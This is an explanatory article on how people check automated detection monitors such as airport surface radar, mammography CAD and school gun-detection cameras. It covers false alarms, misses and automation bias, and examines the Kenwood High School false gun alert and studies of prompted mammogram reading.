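# Human checking of automated monitors and the detections they miss

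## What does an automated monitor tell the person who watches it?

An automated monitor is a system that watches sensor data and reports the objects or events it detects there. In airport towers, monitors turn radar echoes into moving symbols and warn of collisions. In hospitals they mark suspicious regions on scans, and in security work they detect intruders on camera feeds or weapons in X-rayed bags. Most of these monitors only raise alerts, which are messages that something needs attention. The operator, the person who reads the output, decides what to do. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed automated factories, flight decks and power-plant control rooms as systems in which an automated subsystem makes preprogrammed decisions about the state of a process and a person works behind it.

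The monitor can raise a false alarm, an alert with no real event behind it, or it can miss a real event and raise no alert. An operator can check a false alarm because the alert appears on the screen, but a miss puts nothing there to check. How much an operator can do about either error depends on what the system has discarded before anything reaches the display.

### From sensor to operator

Airport surface radar is a useful example because its engineers have documented every step. *Airport Surveillance Processing Chain for High Resolution Radar*, by Galati, Leonardi and colleagues, describes a radar that swept the airfield at Marco Polo airport in Venice once a second from a 22-metre trellis.

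Each radar sweep produces a grid of roughly 1,000 distance steps by 4,000 directions, and each cell holds a number from 0 to 255 for the strength of the echo. This grid is the raw data, the sensor signal before the monitor filters or interprets it. These data are already incomplete. The radar reaches 3 km in clear weather, but its nominal range in heavy rain is only a little over 1.2 km. It resolves distance in steps of 3 metres, so two small objects closer together than that can end up as a single number.

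Next, the processor applies a threshold to separate cells that may contain an object from cells that hold only background. A single fixed threshold would not work because background strength varies widely. In the Venice recordings, asphalt averaged 22 on the 0–255 scale, thin-echoing grass 43, stronger grass 87 and buildings 176. The processor therefore calculates the threshold from the background, in space or over time, to keep the rate of false detections steady. Later stages receive nothing that falls below the threshold. In designs that average past sweeps, an aircraft waiting at a stop bar gradually raises its own threshold and can go undetected.

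Galati and colleagues give the usual requirement as a detection probability of at least 90% and a false-alarm probability below one in a million. Because the grid has more than four million cells, a radar right at the false-alarm limit would still produce about four false detections every second.

The next stage, the plot extractor, joins neighbouring cells into a single "plot" and summarises it by its centre, extent, cell count, and mean and maximum brightness. A tracker then links plots from successive sweeps into a track, a running estimate of one object's position and movement. It predicts where the object should be on the next sweep and updates the track only with a plot inside a window around that point. Heavy smoothing gives better positions on a straight taxiway but makes the tracker more likely to lose an aircraft that turns.

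Monitors that examine single images use a classifier instead of the radar's tracker. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a tool that examines CT scans of the head for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. If the hospital sets a cut-off on that probability, a person who looks only at alerts can't distinguish a scan just under the cut-off from one with a score near zero, because neither produces an alert.

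The alert rule comes after these stages and works on tracks or scores, without access to the echoes, so faults from earlier stages carry into it. At Dallas/Fort Worth airport, Gertz and Grappel (2007), in *Surveillance Improvement Algorithms for Airport Surface Detection Equipment Model X (ASDE-X)*, traced wrong signals from runway warning lights to false tracks, tracks that jumped to false positions, tracks that split in two and invalid speeds. Faults can also prevent an alert, as they did before a fatal runway collision at New York's LaGuardia airport in March 2026. According to AVweb's *NTSB Prelim*, a summary of the investigators' preliminary report, the surface system could not reliably track a group of emergency vehicles that carried no transponders (radio units that identify a vehicle), so it predicted no conflict with the landing jet.

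Finally, the display shows the remaining objects as labeled symbols, and the operator, who usually has other work to do, looks at some of them.

### Four outcomes and a million clips

Evaluators judge a monitor by comparing its output with ground truth, meaning what really happened, established independently of the monitor. Each case is a hit (an event with an alert), a miss (an event without an alert), a false alarm (an alert without an event), or a correct silence (no event and no alert).

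Suppose a camera system examines 1,000,000 short clips, of which 100 show a real event. It detects 90% of real events and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the clips that show nothing. (The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic holds for any monitor.)

| | Real event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 hits | about 1,000 false alarms | about 1,090 |
| No alert | 10 misses | about 998,900 correct silences | about 998,910 |
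| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real events that the monitor detects, here 90 out of 100. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are real events, here 90 out of about 1,090, or 8%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are real events, here one in 10,000. The unflagged pool is the set of clips that raised no alert, here about 998,910, including all ten misses.

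The camera system produces eleven false alarms for every real event mostly because the events are rare, though an operator might conclude that the system is poor. With sensitivity *s*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*, the positive predictive value is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). If events were a hundred times as common, one clip in a hundred, the same system would produce 9,000 hits and 990 false alarms, and 90% of its alerts would be real. Likewise, according to MedCalc, a reference source on medical statistics, the same test has different predictive values in a specialist clinic, where the disease is common, and in community screening, where it is not. In air traffic control, Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, cite work indicating that well over half the alarms from some conflict-detection systems may be false.

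Overall accuracy, the share of all cases that the monitor gets right, is close to useless here. The camera system is right on 99.9% of clips, but a system that never raised an alert would be right on 99.99%.

A designer can make a monitor more sensitive by lowering its alert threshold, but it will then raise more false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe tested two thresholds with student pilots who had to keep a cursor on target while watching a traffic display for conflicts. With a neutral threshold, the simple on-off alert caught 36 of 46 conflicts and raised 10 false alarms on 34 harmless encounters. With a lower threshold, it caught 42 conflicts and raised 16 false alarms. More than half of these encounters were real conflicts, a far higher proportion than a pilot would meet in service. If conflicts had been rarer, the same shift in threshold would have added many more false alarms for each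 extra conflict caught.

### What a check of the alerts can change

An operator who never makes a mistake would reject the 1,000 false alarms among the 1,090 camera alerts and keep the 90 real events. Every report would then be true, but the ten events the monitor missed would still go unreported because nobody would have opened those clips.

In practice, operators also reject some real alerts. If this operator confirms 95% of them, the whole system detects 85.5 of the 100 events on average, so its sensitivity falls from 90% to 85.5%. In general, when the operator reviews only alerts, the system's sensitivity is the monitor's sensitivity multiplied by the share of real alerts that the operator confirms. That share cannot exceed one, so this kind of review can lower sensitivity but cannot raise it. The loss may be worth accepting to remove a thousand false alarms.

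In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) distinguish the tool's errors from those of the person and tool together. They have in mind a user who sees the raw data as well as the prompts. A radiologist, for example, sees the whole mammogram (a breast X-ray), including the parts the software left unmarked, and so may find something the software missed. If the monitor detects a share *s* of events, and the operator confirms a share *c* of its correct alerts and finds a share *u* of its misses unaided, the system's sensitivity is *sc* + (1 − *s*)*u*.

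In the camera example, an operator who confirms 95% of real alerts must also find 45% of the monitor's misses just to match the 90% that the monitor detects alone. At ten seconds a clip, viewing the alerts takes about three hours, and viewing the unflagged clips takes about 2,775 hours. A radiologist can look over a whole mammogram, but nobody will watch every unflagged clip.

The rate *u* may be lower than the same person's detection rate without a monitor. Alberdi and colleagues argue that a missing highlight can lead even an experienced radar operator to overlook a target he would otherwise have seen. One name for this effect is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a monitor's output, or lack of output, without adequate checking. Alberdi and colleagues think the causes are more varied than the name suggests.

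### Compliance, reliance and the meaning of silence

Joachim Meyer, a researcher on warnings, distinguished two ways of following a monitor. Compliance means acting on an alert, and reliance means treating the absence of an alert as a sign that all is well. According to Alberdi and colleagues, too much compliance leads an operator to act on false alarms, and too much reliance leads the operator to do nothing when the monitor misses a problem.

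One would expect false alarms to reduce only compliance and misses to reduce only reliance. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tested this in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* with 60 students, who had two seconds per image to look for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers. In some rounds, a red light for "threat" or a green light for "no threat" came before each image. The researchers varied how often each colour was right and measured how much the light changed a student's readiness to report a target, compared with rounds without a light.

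Compliance was as expected, and stayed much the same whether green was right 75% or 95% of the time. Reliance was more surprising. In two groups the green light was right 90% of the time, yet students relied on it only where red was right 95% of the time. Where red was right 75% of the time, the measure showed no reliance on green. False alarms had apparently undermined the students' trust in green as well. In every condition, students with both the light and the image told targets from non-targets less well than they would have by simply following the light.

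An operator for whom only 8% of alerts are real will not necessarily stop trusting silence. Half of the students' images contained a target, a green light marked every all-clear, and feedback followed each answer. The camera operator has none of this. Silence is right 99.999% of the time, mainly because events are so rare, and nobody tells the operator about the ten exceptions. Alberdi and colleagues point out that users can correctly learn to associate "no prompt" with "probably no target", and then search less. An operator who does this is reasoning well from experience but will still miss what the monitor misses.

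When an alerts-only screen shows no alerts, it looks the same whether there is nothing to detect, the monitor has missed something or the monitor is not working. The monitor can miss something that is out of range, under the threshold or without a usable track, as with the vehicles at LaGuardia. Gaube and colleagues list complete breakdown, for instance in a power cut, among the ways AI systems fail.

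Operators cannot easily learn from experience whether a camera system is dead or working. A dead system's silence is correct for 99.99% of clips and a working one's for 99.999%, too small a difference for any operator to notice on the job. The rate of false alarms is a better clue. If the million clips come from 100 cameras over one day, the control room should see an alert about every 80 seconds, so ten quiet minutes would be suspicious. But a single camera raises only about eleven alerts a day, so gaps of two or three hours are normal, and the camera could be dead for most of a day before its silence looked odd.

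### Three ways to cross-check

A cross-check compares the monitor's output with something else before the operator acts on it. The missed detections it can recover depend on where in the chain the operator looks. *The Complexity of Signal Detection* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2008) describes air traffic controllers as continually monitoring the traffic themselves, so a controller may well spot a conflict that the alert rule missed. But if the traffic picture consists of tracks, the controller cannot spot an aircraft that has no track.

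In the first kind of cross-check, the operator examines the raw data by playing the clip, reading the unmarked scan or looking at the radar echoes. In the radar layout that Galati and colleagues draw, the echoes have their own path to the display, bypassing the threshold and the tracker. This check can expose mistakes in thresholding, tracking or classification, but not anything the sensor failed to pick up.

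An independent source, such as a second sensor, can help check a monitor for false and missed detections. Gertz and Grappel automated such a check at Dallas/Fort Worth. Their software graded each position report as false, probably false, probably real or real. It rejected a "probably false" report unless a separate surface radar supported it, and accepted a "probably real" one unless that radar showed nothing at the spot. During the evaluation, they saw no further cases of false tracks triggering lights and noted no loss of real tracks in the areas that mattered most. The second result deserves a little more caution because a wrongly deleted track is much harder to notice than a light that comes on for no reason. Comparing a fused track with one of the sensors that feed it is only a partial check, because the two are not independent.

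Direct sight, the oldest of the three, is the tower controller looking out of the window. It uses no sensor or software, so it has none of their faults, but it requires a clear view. Galati and colleagues note that airports which depend on it must cut traffic in low visibility, down to a single movement at a time. Their radar has a nominal range of 2 km in fog with 50 metres of visibility, and over most of that distance the controller cannot see the ground to check the radar.

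## How do operators check an alert, and how often do they get it right?

Comparing an alert with other evidence is only part of checking it. The operator has to notice the alert, find the evidence behind it, judge whether the event is real, and then act or cancel. If the alert went to several people, someone also has to tell them all the result. A failure at any step can undo good work at the others. If each of the five steps goes right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole process goes right only 77% of the time.

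There are few figures on how often operators handle an alert correctly from start to finish. Laboratory studies measure whether people respond to alerts and how often they choose to check them. Most of what we know about the other steps comes from incidents that ended badly.

### Where each step can fail

The runway collision at Tokyo's Haneda airport shows a failure at the first step. On 2 January 2024, a Japan Airlines A350 landed on top of a Japan Coast Guard aircraft standing on the runway. Five of the six people on the Coast Guard aircraft died, and all 379 on the airliner escaped. When an aircraft approached an occupied runway, the tower's monitor coloured the runway yellow and the aircraft red on the controller's screen. According to the Japan Transport Safety Board's interim report of December 2024, this warning was on the screen before the collision, but the controller in charge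 of the runway did not notice it. The warning made no sound, and the controller had other traffic to handle. The monitor had detected the conflict correctly, so a more accurate one would not have helped.

An operator who notices an alert needs evidence that can show whether it is correct. The next two seconds of video may clear up an ambiguous still image. The evidence must also be independent of any fault that could have caused the alert. If a false track sets off a conflict alert, a controller who checks the alert against the same track will wrongly confirm the conflict.

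Operators can err by forwarding a false alarm or by cancelling a real alert. They usually hear about the first mistake because somebody responds and finds nothing, but they may never discover the second, and so can't learn from it, unless the event does visible harm.

The last two steps depend on the organisation as much as on the operator. A correct judgment changes nothing if the operator has no authority to stop the response, or if other people are still acting on the first message.

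### When most alarms are false

People who cannot check alarms tend to ignore many of them if most are false. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found that about nine in ten participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. If a quarter of the alarms were true, they responded to roughly a quarter of all alarms. The rest responded to nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

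Matching is less accurate than responding to every alarm when most are true, or to none when most are false. If a share *p* of alarms are true and the operator responds to a share *p* of them at random, the operator is right with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². When three in four alarms are true, a matching operator is right 62.5% of the time, while one who responds to every alarm is right 75% of the time. In the earlier camera example, where about 8% of alerts are real, a matching operator would respond to about 90 of the 1,090 alerts and catch about seven of the 90 real events.

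Being right most often is also the wrong goal when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. If *p* is the probability that an unchecked alert is real, responding is worth it when *p* times the harm of ignoring a real event exceeds (1 − *p*) times the harm of responding to a false alert. For the camera system, this means that ignoring a real event has to be about eleven times as harmful as responding to a false alert. With guns in schools, almost anyone would accept that ratio if the response were a guard walking over to look, but the choice is harder if the response is armed police.

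An organisation can also stop responding to alerts altogether by switching the monitor off. According to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026), Hempfield Area High School switched off a system that looked for concealed weapons by how people disturbed Wi-Fi signals, after it kept flagging binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. The superintendent had hoped for 95% accuracy and said the system was nowhere near it. The manufacturer's chief executive described the school as a test site rather than an operational deployment, so the case provides little evidence about finished products.

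### What a chance to look again changes

*Decision-Making and Response Strategies in Interaction with Alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four laboratory experiments, with 256 participants in total, comparing people who could check alarms with people who could not. In the first, participants had no way to check, and most left a significant number of alarms unanswered when half or fewer were true. In the second, participants could look at the underlying data, and the tendency to ignore alarms was much weaker. It stayed weak in the third, where the researchers varied the effort a check required. In the fourth, they varied the workload from other tasks and found that it affected how much access to the data helped.

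Bliss, Jeans and Prioux reported a similar pattern in 1996, in an experiment where participants also had a second task. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, cite both studies as evidence that people given the raw data check most alarms from an unreliable system instead of ignoring them. Checking is better than matching, where people choose at random which alarms to answer, because a check can separate real alarms from false ones.

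Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a University of Michigan dissertation, pooled earlier experiments to estimate how strongly people's behaviour follows a monitor's reliability. Schuler separated checking from "blind" compliance, in which people act on an alarm without looking further. Blind compliance increased as the positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are correct) rose, with a slope of 0.74. If that is a plain slope on percentages, people comply blindly about seven percentage points more often when alarms are right ten points more often. Checking of alarms fell as they became more reliable, with a slope of −0.52.

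Schuler also ran an experiment in which five groups of 25 people had to keep a moving target under control on one display while looking for threats in pictures on another. An automated aid also assessed the pictures, and participants could check its assessments, but doing so took attention away from tracking. As they learned how reliable the aid was, they adjusted how often they checked it from trial to trial and moved towards the strategy Schuler had calculated to be optimal. In later work, he found that participants accepted less accurate threat detection so that they could give more attention to tracking.

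A busy operator who skips a check is not necessarily careless. In Schuler's task, skipping a check was reasonable because points gained on one display could make up for points lost on the other. In a control room, doing well on one task may not make up for errors on another, and operators seldom get feedback after each decision.

Checking every alert carefully can take more time than one person has. If each of the camera example's 1,090 daily alerts needed two minutes instead of ten seconds, checking them all would take about 36 hours a day. A manager would then have to pay for more staff, accept shorter checks, or raise the alert threshold and miss more events.

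Telling people how reliable the monitor is helps only a little. Schuler gave some participants likelihood information, as either predictive values or frequencies, and gave others none. Those with the information adjusted their behaviour slightly faster. The others learned much the same thing from feedback, which most operators do not get.

### Do false alarms also weaken trust in silence?

Several researchers hold that misses make people rely less on a monitor's silence, while false alarms reduce both this reliance and people's compliance with alarms. The experiment with red and green lights was consistent with this view, since students relied less on a green light when the red one was often wrong. Wiczorek and Meyer cite two other teams with similar results, and some researchers have concluded that false alarms are at least as harmful as misses.

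Wiczorek and Meyer added the option to check, which none of these earlier experiments had offered. Their 72 students searched blurred grids for the digit 3, as in the experiment with the lights, but saw each grid for one second and received a cue from an automated aid. They could answer at once or give up two points to see the grid for three more seconds. A correct answer earned ten points and a wrong one lost ten, so a second look was worth the two points if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points.

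One group of students had an aid that was prone to false alarms. Its alarms were right 60% of the time and its all-clears 80% of the time. These figures were reversed for a second group, and both were 80% for a third. Half of the students thought they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, and the other half thought they were sorting two harmless kinds of tissue with a decision aid.

In the cancer version, students whose aid was prone to false alarms often rechecked both its alarms and its all-clears, while those whose aid was prone to misses mainly rechecked the all-clears. The claim predicts this unequal pattern, but it did not appear in the tissue version, where students with the false-alarm-prone aid rarely rechecked either alarms or all-clears.

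The statistical support for this pattern is weaker than the averages suggest. If the claim is right, the type of aid should change which cues people recheck, but the analysis found no significant effect of that kind. People did recheck all-clears more than alarms overall, and the cancer story increased this difference. Dividing the students among three aids and two stories left only about a dozen in each group, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

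People may also be more afraid of missing something than of raising a false alarm, so any doubt about the monitor first reduces their trust in its all-clears. This explanation fits the results at least as well as the first one. Students whose aid was right 80% of the time on both alarms and all-clears still rechecked the all-clears more often. Wiczorek and Meyer lean towards this view but do not regard the matter as settled.

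Schuler's results count against the strong form of the claim. His participants adapted separately to alarms and all-clears, according to the reliability of each. In his pooled data, checking fell more steeply as all-clears became more reliable (slope −0.90) than as alarms did (−0.52), though the difference was only marginally significant. This again suggests that people are especially sensitive to unreliable all-clears, but it doesn't show that false alarms cause that sensitivity.

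The safest conclusion is that false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. False alarms can also reduce reliance, depending on the task and on whether people can check the result and learn from it. Lower reliance can sometimes help, because a student who rechecks an all-clear may find a missed target, but an operator with nearly a million silent clips cannot recheck them all.

In all these experiments the same person checked the alert and gave the answer. At work, the person who checks often has to rely on others to act on the result.

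### Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, police with guns drawn confronted four students outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, where they were waiting for a ride home after football practice. One of the students, a 16-year-old, had been holding a bag of crisps. The police were responding to a false alarm that safety staff had cancelled 17 minutes earlier.

The alert came from Omnilert, software that searches the school district's camera images for guns. The district had a three-year, $2.6 million contract covering 9,500 cameras, according to The Baltimore Banner. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained staff in the Department of School Safety review each alert and either validate or cancel it. They notify the police if they validate it, and nobody takes further action if they cancel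 it. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only for awareness.

The district published this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | The executive director of school safety, a safety manager and a police department official review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer (a police officer assigned to the school), who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
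| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

There had been an even earlier human check. An Omnilert spokesperson told CBS News, for *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*, that the image closely resembled a gun and that the company had "verified and forwarded" it within seconds. So the first reviewer passed a false alarm and the second group of reviewers caught it, which is what a second check is for. (CBS News also places the cancellation after the police search, but this conflicts with the district's timeline.)

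Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated and reported the following month. According to The Baltimore Banner's account of the findings, fifteen people received the alert, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The principal opened the alert in a text message, followed the link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The investigators thought that zooming in on the student's hand on a phone could make a user overlook the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal told them she noticed the cancellation only after she had watched the video, tried to contact safety staff and spoken to police, who told her that officers had cleared the grounds.

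By this account, the principal checked the alert by looking at the raw data and trying to reach the people whose job was to judge it. But three others had already completed the same check, and she repeated it on a small screen with less practice than they had. In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the students' lawyer, Lon Engel, puts the county's false positives at twelve a day. If he is right, the central staff see thousands a year, while a principal sees only those from one school.

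The cancellation also had to reach people who were acting on a different message from the original alert. At 7:04 the alert was a request to look at a picture. By 7:23 it had become a report of a person with a weapon, and the first officer on the scene was responding to that report. The inspector general noted that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

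The investigators concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, while a company spokesperson had attributed the alert to the lighting on the bag. The investigators found no evidence that the software was biased by race or gender, but the student's grandfather still believes that race played a part in both the alert and the principal's response. The school system said that administrators had been trained in person before the software went live, but it had no attendance logs to prove it. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people get the alerts, using the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and training senior school staff and police twice a year.

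The inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the district's alerts had required a call to the police. According to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*, the students treat this in their lawsuit as a finding that more than 99% were false positives. But an alert can be correct and still need no call, for example if it detects a real gun on a police officer's belt. Still, the share of alerts that showed a dangerous weapon must have been very low.

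The four students filed the suit on 17 November 2026 against Omnilert, the county, its school board, the principal, the executive director of school safety and police officers. No court has ruled on their allegations. According to the complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, the alert carried a 90% confidence rating, and the principal sent a screenshot of the student to the resource officer more than ten minutes after the cancellation. A 90% rating is the software's score for one image and does not mean that nine in ten such alerts show guns.

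The students allege that the principal overrode the cancellation, but the inspector general found that she had not seen it. The difference matters because a clearer message might have stopped a principal who didn't know about the cancellation, but probably not one who knew and disagreed. The students also allege that the responding officers had the picture and did not look at it before drawing their guns. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarises the students' account of the encounter, in which at least six police cars arrived and officers ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them.

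They are asking for damages and for an order to stop the school system from using Omnilert until it improves its training and procedures. Omnilert has apologised to the students for what they went through. In its statement to WMAR-2 News, it argued that the case showed the value of human review and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The procedure at Kenwood did not ensure this, because any of the fifteen recipients could start a police response with a phone call, whatever the reviewers had decided.

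### When the reviewer passes a false alarm

ZeroEyes, another company that looks for guns in camera images, has its own staff review each detection before alerting the school or the police. A detection that the reviewers reject never reaches a principal's phone, which avoids some of the trouble at Kenwood. It also makes the system depend heavily on the reviewers' judgment.

In December 2025, a middle school in Florida went into lockdown after software flagged a student who was holding a clarinet like a rifle and the reviewer passed the image on as a possible gun. The company defended the decision as cautious. A reviewer has a picture, a few seconds and a strong reason to err towards raising the alarm, because dismissing a real gun would have terrible consequences. Everyone in Florida followed the procedure and the error was in the review itself, whereas at Kenwood the police came even though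 the reviewers had rejected the alert.

A ZeroEyes executive told KTNV, a Las Vegas television station, that the company had sent clients about 4,000 alerts so far in 2026 and that more than 160 had led to police apprehensions. That is about 4% of alerts, but the positive predictive value could be much higher or lower.

Some of the other 3,840 alerts may have shown real guns whose owners left before the police came or were carrying them legally. Clients may also count different things as alerts. A security officer at one school told KTNV that the company notifies them even about things that are "somewhat suspicious". But an apprehension does not prove that there was a gun, and KTNV notes that it does not necessarily mean an arrest. The police at Kenwood handcuffed four students who had no weapon, and a count of apprehensions could have included that false alarm as a success.

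The figures also cover only the alerts that passed review. To measure the reviewers' accuracy, one would need to know how many detections they rejected and how many of those showed real guns. Measuring the whole system would also require counting the guns the software never flagged. In January 2025, for example, Omnilert's software did not flag the gun used in the shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville.

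## Do operators notice what the monitor has missed?

Radiologists and baggage screeners, unlike a school that receives only alerts, see the raw data even when the monitor raises no alert, so they have a chance to catch what it misses. People working independently of a monitor can find a good share of its misses. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* examines a plan to let an AI dismiss low-risk mammograms so that no radiologist reads them. The AI would have dismissed 223 cancers. Radiologists working in the ordinary way had recalled 141 of those patients (63%) for further tests. (The AI would have kept 66 cancers that the radiologists missed.) The 63% corresponds to *u* in the earlier formula, the share of misses that the operator finds, but the AI did not influence these radiologists, and someone who can see that the software has marked nothing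 may do worse.

### Errors of omission and commission

An omission error is a failure to act on a real event because no alert came, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour because the software marked nothing on the scan. A commission error is following a wrong alert or recommendation despite better evidence against it. The reviewer who accepted a clarinet as a possible gun may have made this kind of error.

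In the late 1990s, researchers found both errors in simulated flight, first among professional pilots and then among students. Skitka and colleagues told the students that an automated aid was not completely reliable but that all the other instruments were. According to the 2009 review by Alberdi and colleagues, many students followed the aid even when the other instruments contradicted it. Compared with students who had no aid, those with a reliable aid gave more correct responses, but those whose aid occasionally failed made more errors.

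Skitka and colleagues blamed complacency, which roughly means checking an automated system less closely than it needs. Researchers had mostly studied complacency in people who supervise automation and automation bias in people who take its advice. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed both literatures and argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it.

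On this account, an operator may never look at the evidence that would expose a miss, or may look straight at it without taking it in. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes a study in which 24 radiologists looked for nodules in lung scans. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan, and about 83% of the radiologists did not notice it. The radiologists had no automated aid, so the study did not test automation bias, but it shows that trained people can miss something in plain view while concentrating on something else.

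Ordinary reading errors support the same conclusion. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* cites estimates that radiologists never searched the area containing the lesion in 24–36% of missed targets in mammography. In most of the other cases, they presumably looked at the right area but either didn't recognise the lesion or dismissed it. A record that an operator opened an image, or even looked at the right part of it, is therefore weak evidence that they checked it properly.

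### Mammograms with and without prompts

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) tested trained readers on cancers that CAD software had missed. The software printed marks, called prompts, over areas of a mammogram that might show cancer. In an earlier evaluation, its sensitivity was around 90%, and it printed about two prompts per case.

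Twenty readers from three British screening centres examined mammograms from 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer. The researchers deliberately included many cancers that the software had missed. It had put prompts only in the wrong places on 11 of them and no prompts at all on nine. The readers knew the software from an earlier trial, and nobody told them that it would do so much worse this time.

Mammogram readers who saw automated prompts recalled only 52% of the women with cancer. The researchers had not planned a comparison group, but the result was so low that they wondered whether the cases were too hard. They gave the same mammograms to 19 other readers without prompts, and this group recalled 68%.

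| How the software had marked the cancer | Recalled by readers with prompts | Recalled by readers without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly (10 cancers) | 81% | 90% |
| Only in the wrong place (11 cancers) | 53% | 66% |
| Not at all (9 cancers) | 21% | 46% |

The gap was widest for the unmarked cancers. Six experienced readers then re-examined the cancers, knowing where each one was, and the researchers used their comments to class six cancers as probably invisible on a mammogram. Excluding those six cancers, the detection rate for unmarked cancers was 33% with prompts and 54% without them.

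These percentages are based on very few images. Four of the six invisible cancers were unmarked, so the second comparison covers only five unmarked cancers. Sixteen of the 20 readers with prompts recalled the same one of these five, which accounts for about half of that group's successes.

The researchers also could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they only thought of the second group after seeing the first results. The readers without prompts did better even on correctly marked cancers, where prompts should have helped, and they recalled slightly more healthy women. Neither difference was statistically significant, but both would be expected if the second group was simply readier to recall. If that readiness explains the nine-point gap on correctly marked cancers, it may also explain about nine points of the 25-point gap on unmarked ones. Subtracting those nine points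 is a crude correction, but it leaves a gap of 16 points, or 12 without the invisible cancers. The effect is probably real, but it may be about half the size of the headline figures.

Ten of the twenty readers with prompts filled in a questionnaire afterwards. Five of them thought the prompts had been more useful than in the earlier trial because fewer seemed distracting. In fact, there were fewer correct prompts on cancers. An operator can therefore mistake a monitor that has begun to miss things for one that has improved.

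### What a missing prompt does to a reader

Alberdi and colleagues suspect that some readers noticed the suspicious area but took the missing prompt as reassurance that it was harmless. The readers had instructions to study the films in the normal way before looking at the computer's output, so some of them had probably already seen the area by then. Less careful searching when no prompts appeared is therefore probably not the whole explanation. The software's makers intended it only to draw attention to features, not to help classify them.

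The review by Alberdi and colleagues describes another, less obvious way the same error can occur. A screening service can recall only a limited number of women. If prompts lead readers to recall more women, the readers may compensate by demanding stronger evidence for anything without a prompt. Each borderline decision then looks reasonable, but the readers send home some women with cancer whom they would previously have recalled.

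Operators can make these errors without much faith in the software. In the mammography work, readers could make them even while saying they mistrusted it. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a survey in which only two of 65 radiologists said they trusted their AI when it conflicted with their initial impression. Such distrust may not prevent automation bias, because a conflict can arise only after the radiologist has formed an impression. A radiologist who would never let software overrule a finding may still search an unmarked scan too briefly to find anything.

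### Prompts that help some readers and harm others

Taylor and colleagues ran the earlier trial, which had a stronger design. Fifty readers each examined 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, once with prompts and once without. On average, the prompts did not significantly change how many cancers or how many healthy women the readers recalled.

An average of zero can hide gains and losses that cancel out. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalyzed the trial's data to look for them. They defined a cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without prompts. They measured each reader's skill as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, where specificity is the share of healthy women whom the reader correctly does not recall. A reader who recalls women at random scores 0 and a perfect reader scores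 1. They then estimated how likely a reader of a given skill was to recall a cancer of a given difficulty, with and without prompts.

Prompts raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8) for the 44 less skilled readers on the 45 easier cancers, or about 32 more correct decisions out of nearly 2,000. They lowered sensitivity by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7) for the six most skilled readers on the 15 hardest cancers, or about 13 fewer correct decisions out of 90.

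The software correctly marked 82% of the easier cancers but only 27% of the difficult ones, so it helped least with the cancers people most needed help finding. This also makes it harder to rely on operators to catch what the software misses. If the same cancers are hard for people and software to detect, then the ones the software misses will be harder than average to find, even for someone who ignores its marks.

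The true loss is probably smaller than 14.5 points. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the cutoffs between groups after seeing where the effects lay. They also picked the six best readers by their scores without prompts, and some of those six may have scored unusually well that day and would have scored lower the next time anyway. The researchers thought this unlikely to have mattered much, because skill scores and sensitivity were only weakly related. But when they divided the cancers by whether the software had marked them correctly, they found no significant effect in either group, so the analysis does not link the loss to missing prompts in particular. The direction of the effect still fits the experiment on unmarked cancers.

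### Rare targets

Even without a monitor, people miss rare things more often than common ones, which is called the low-prevalence effect. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues found that the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30% when the researchers cut the proportion of images with a target from 50% to 1%.

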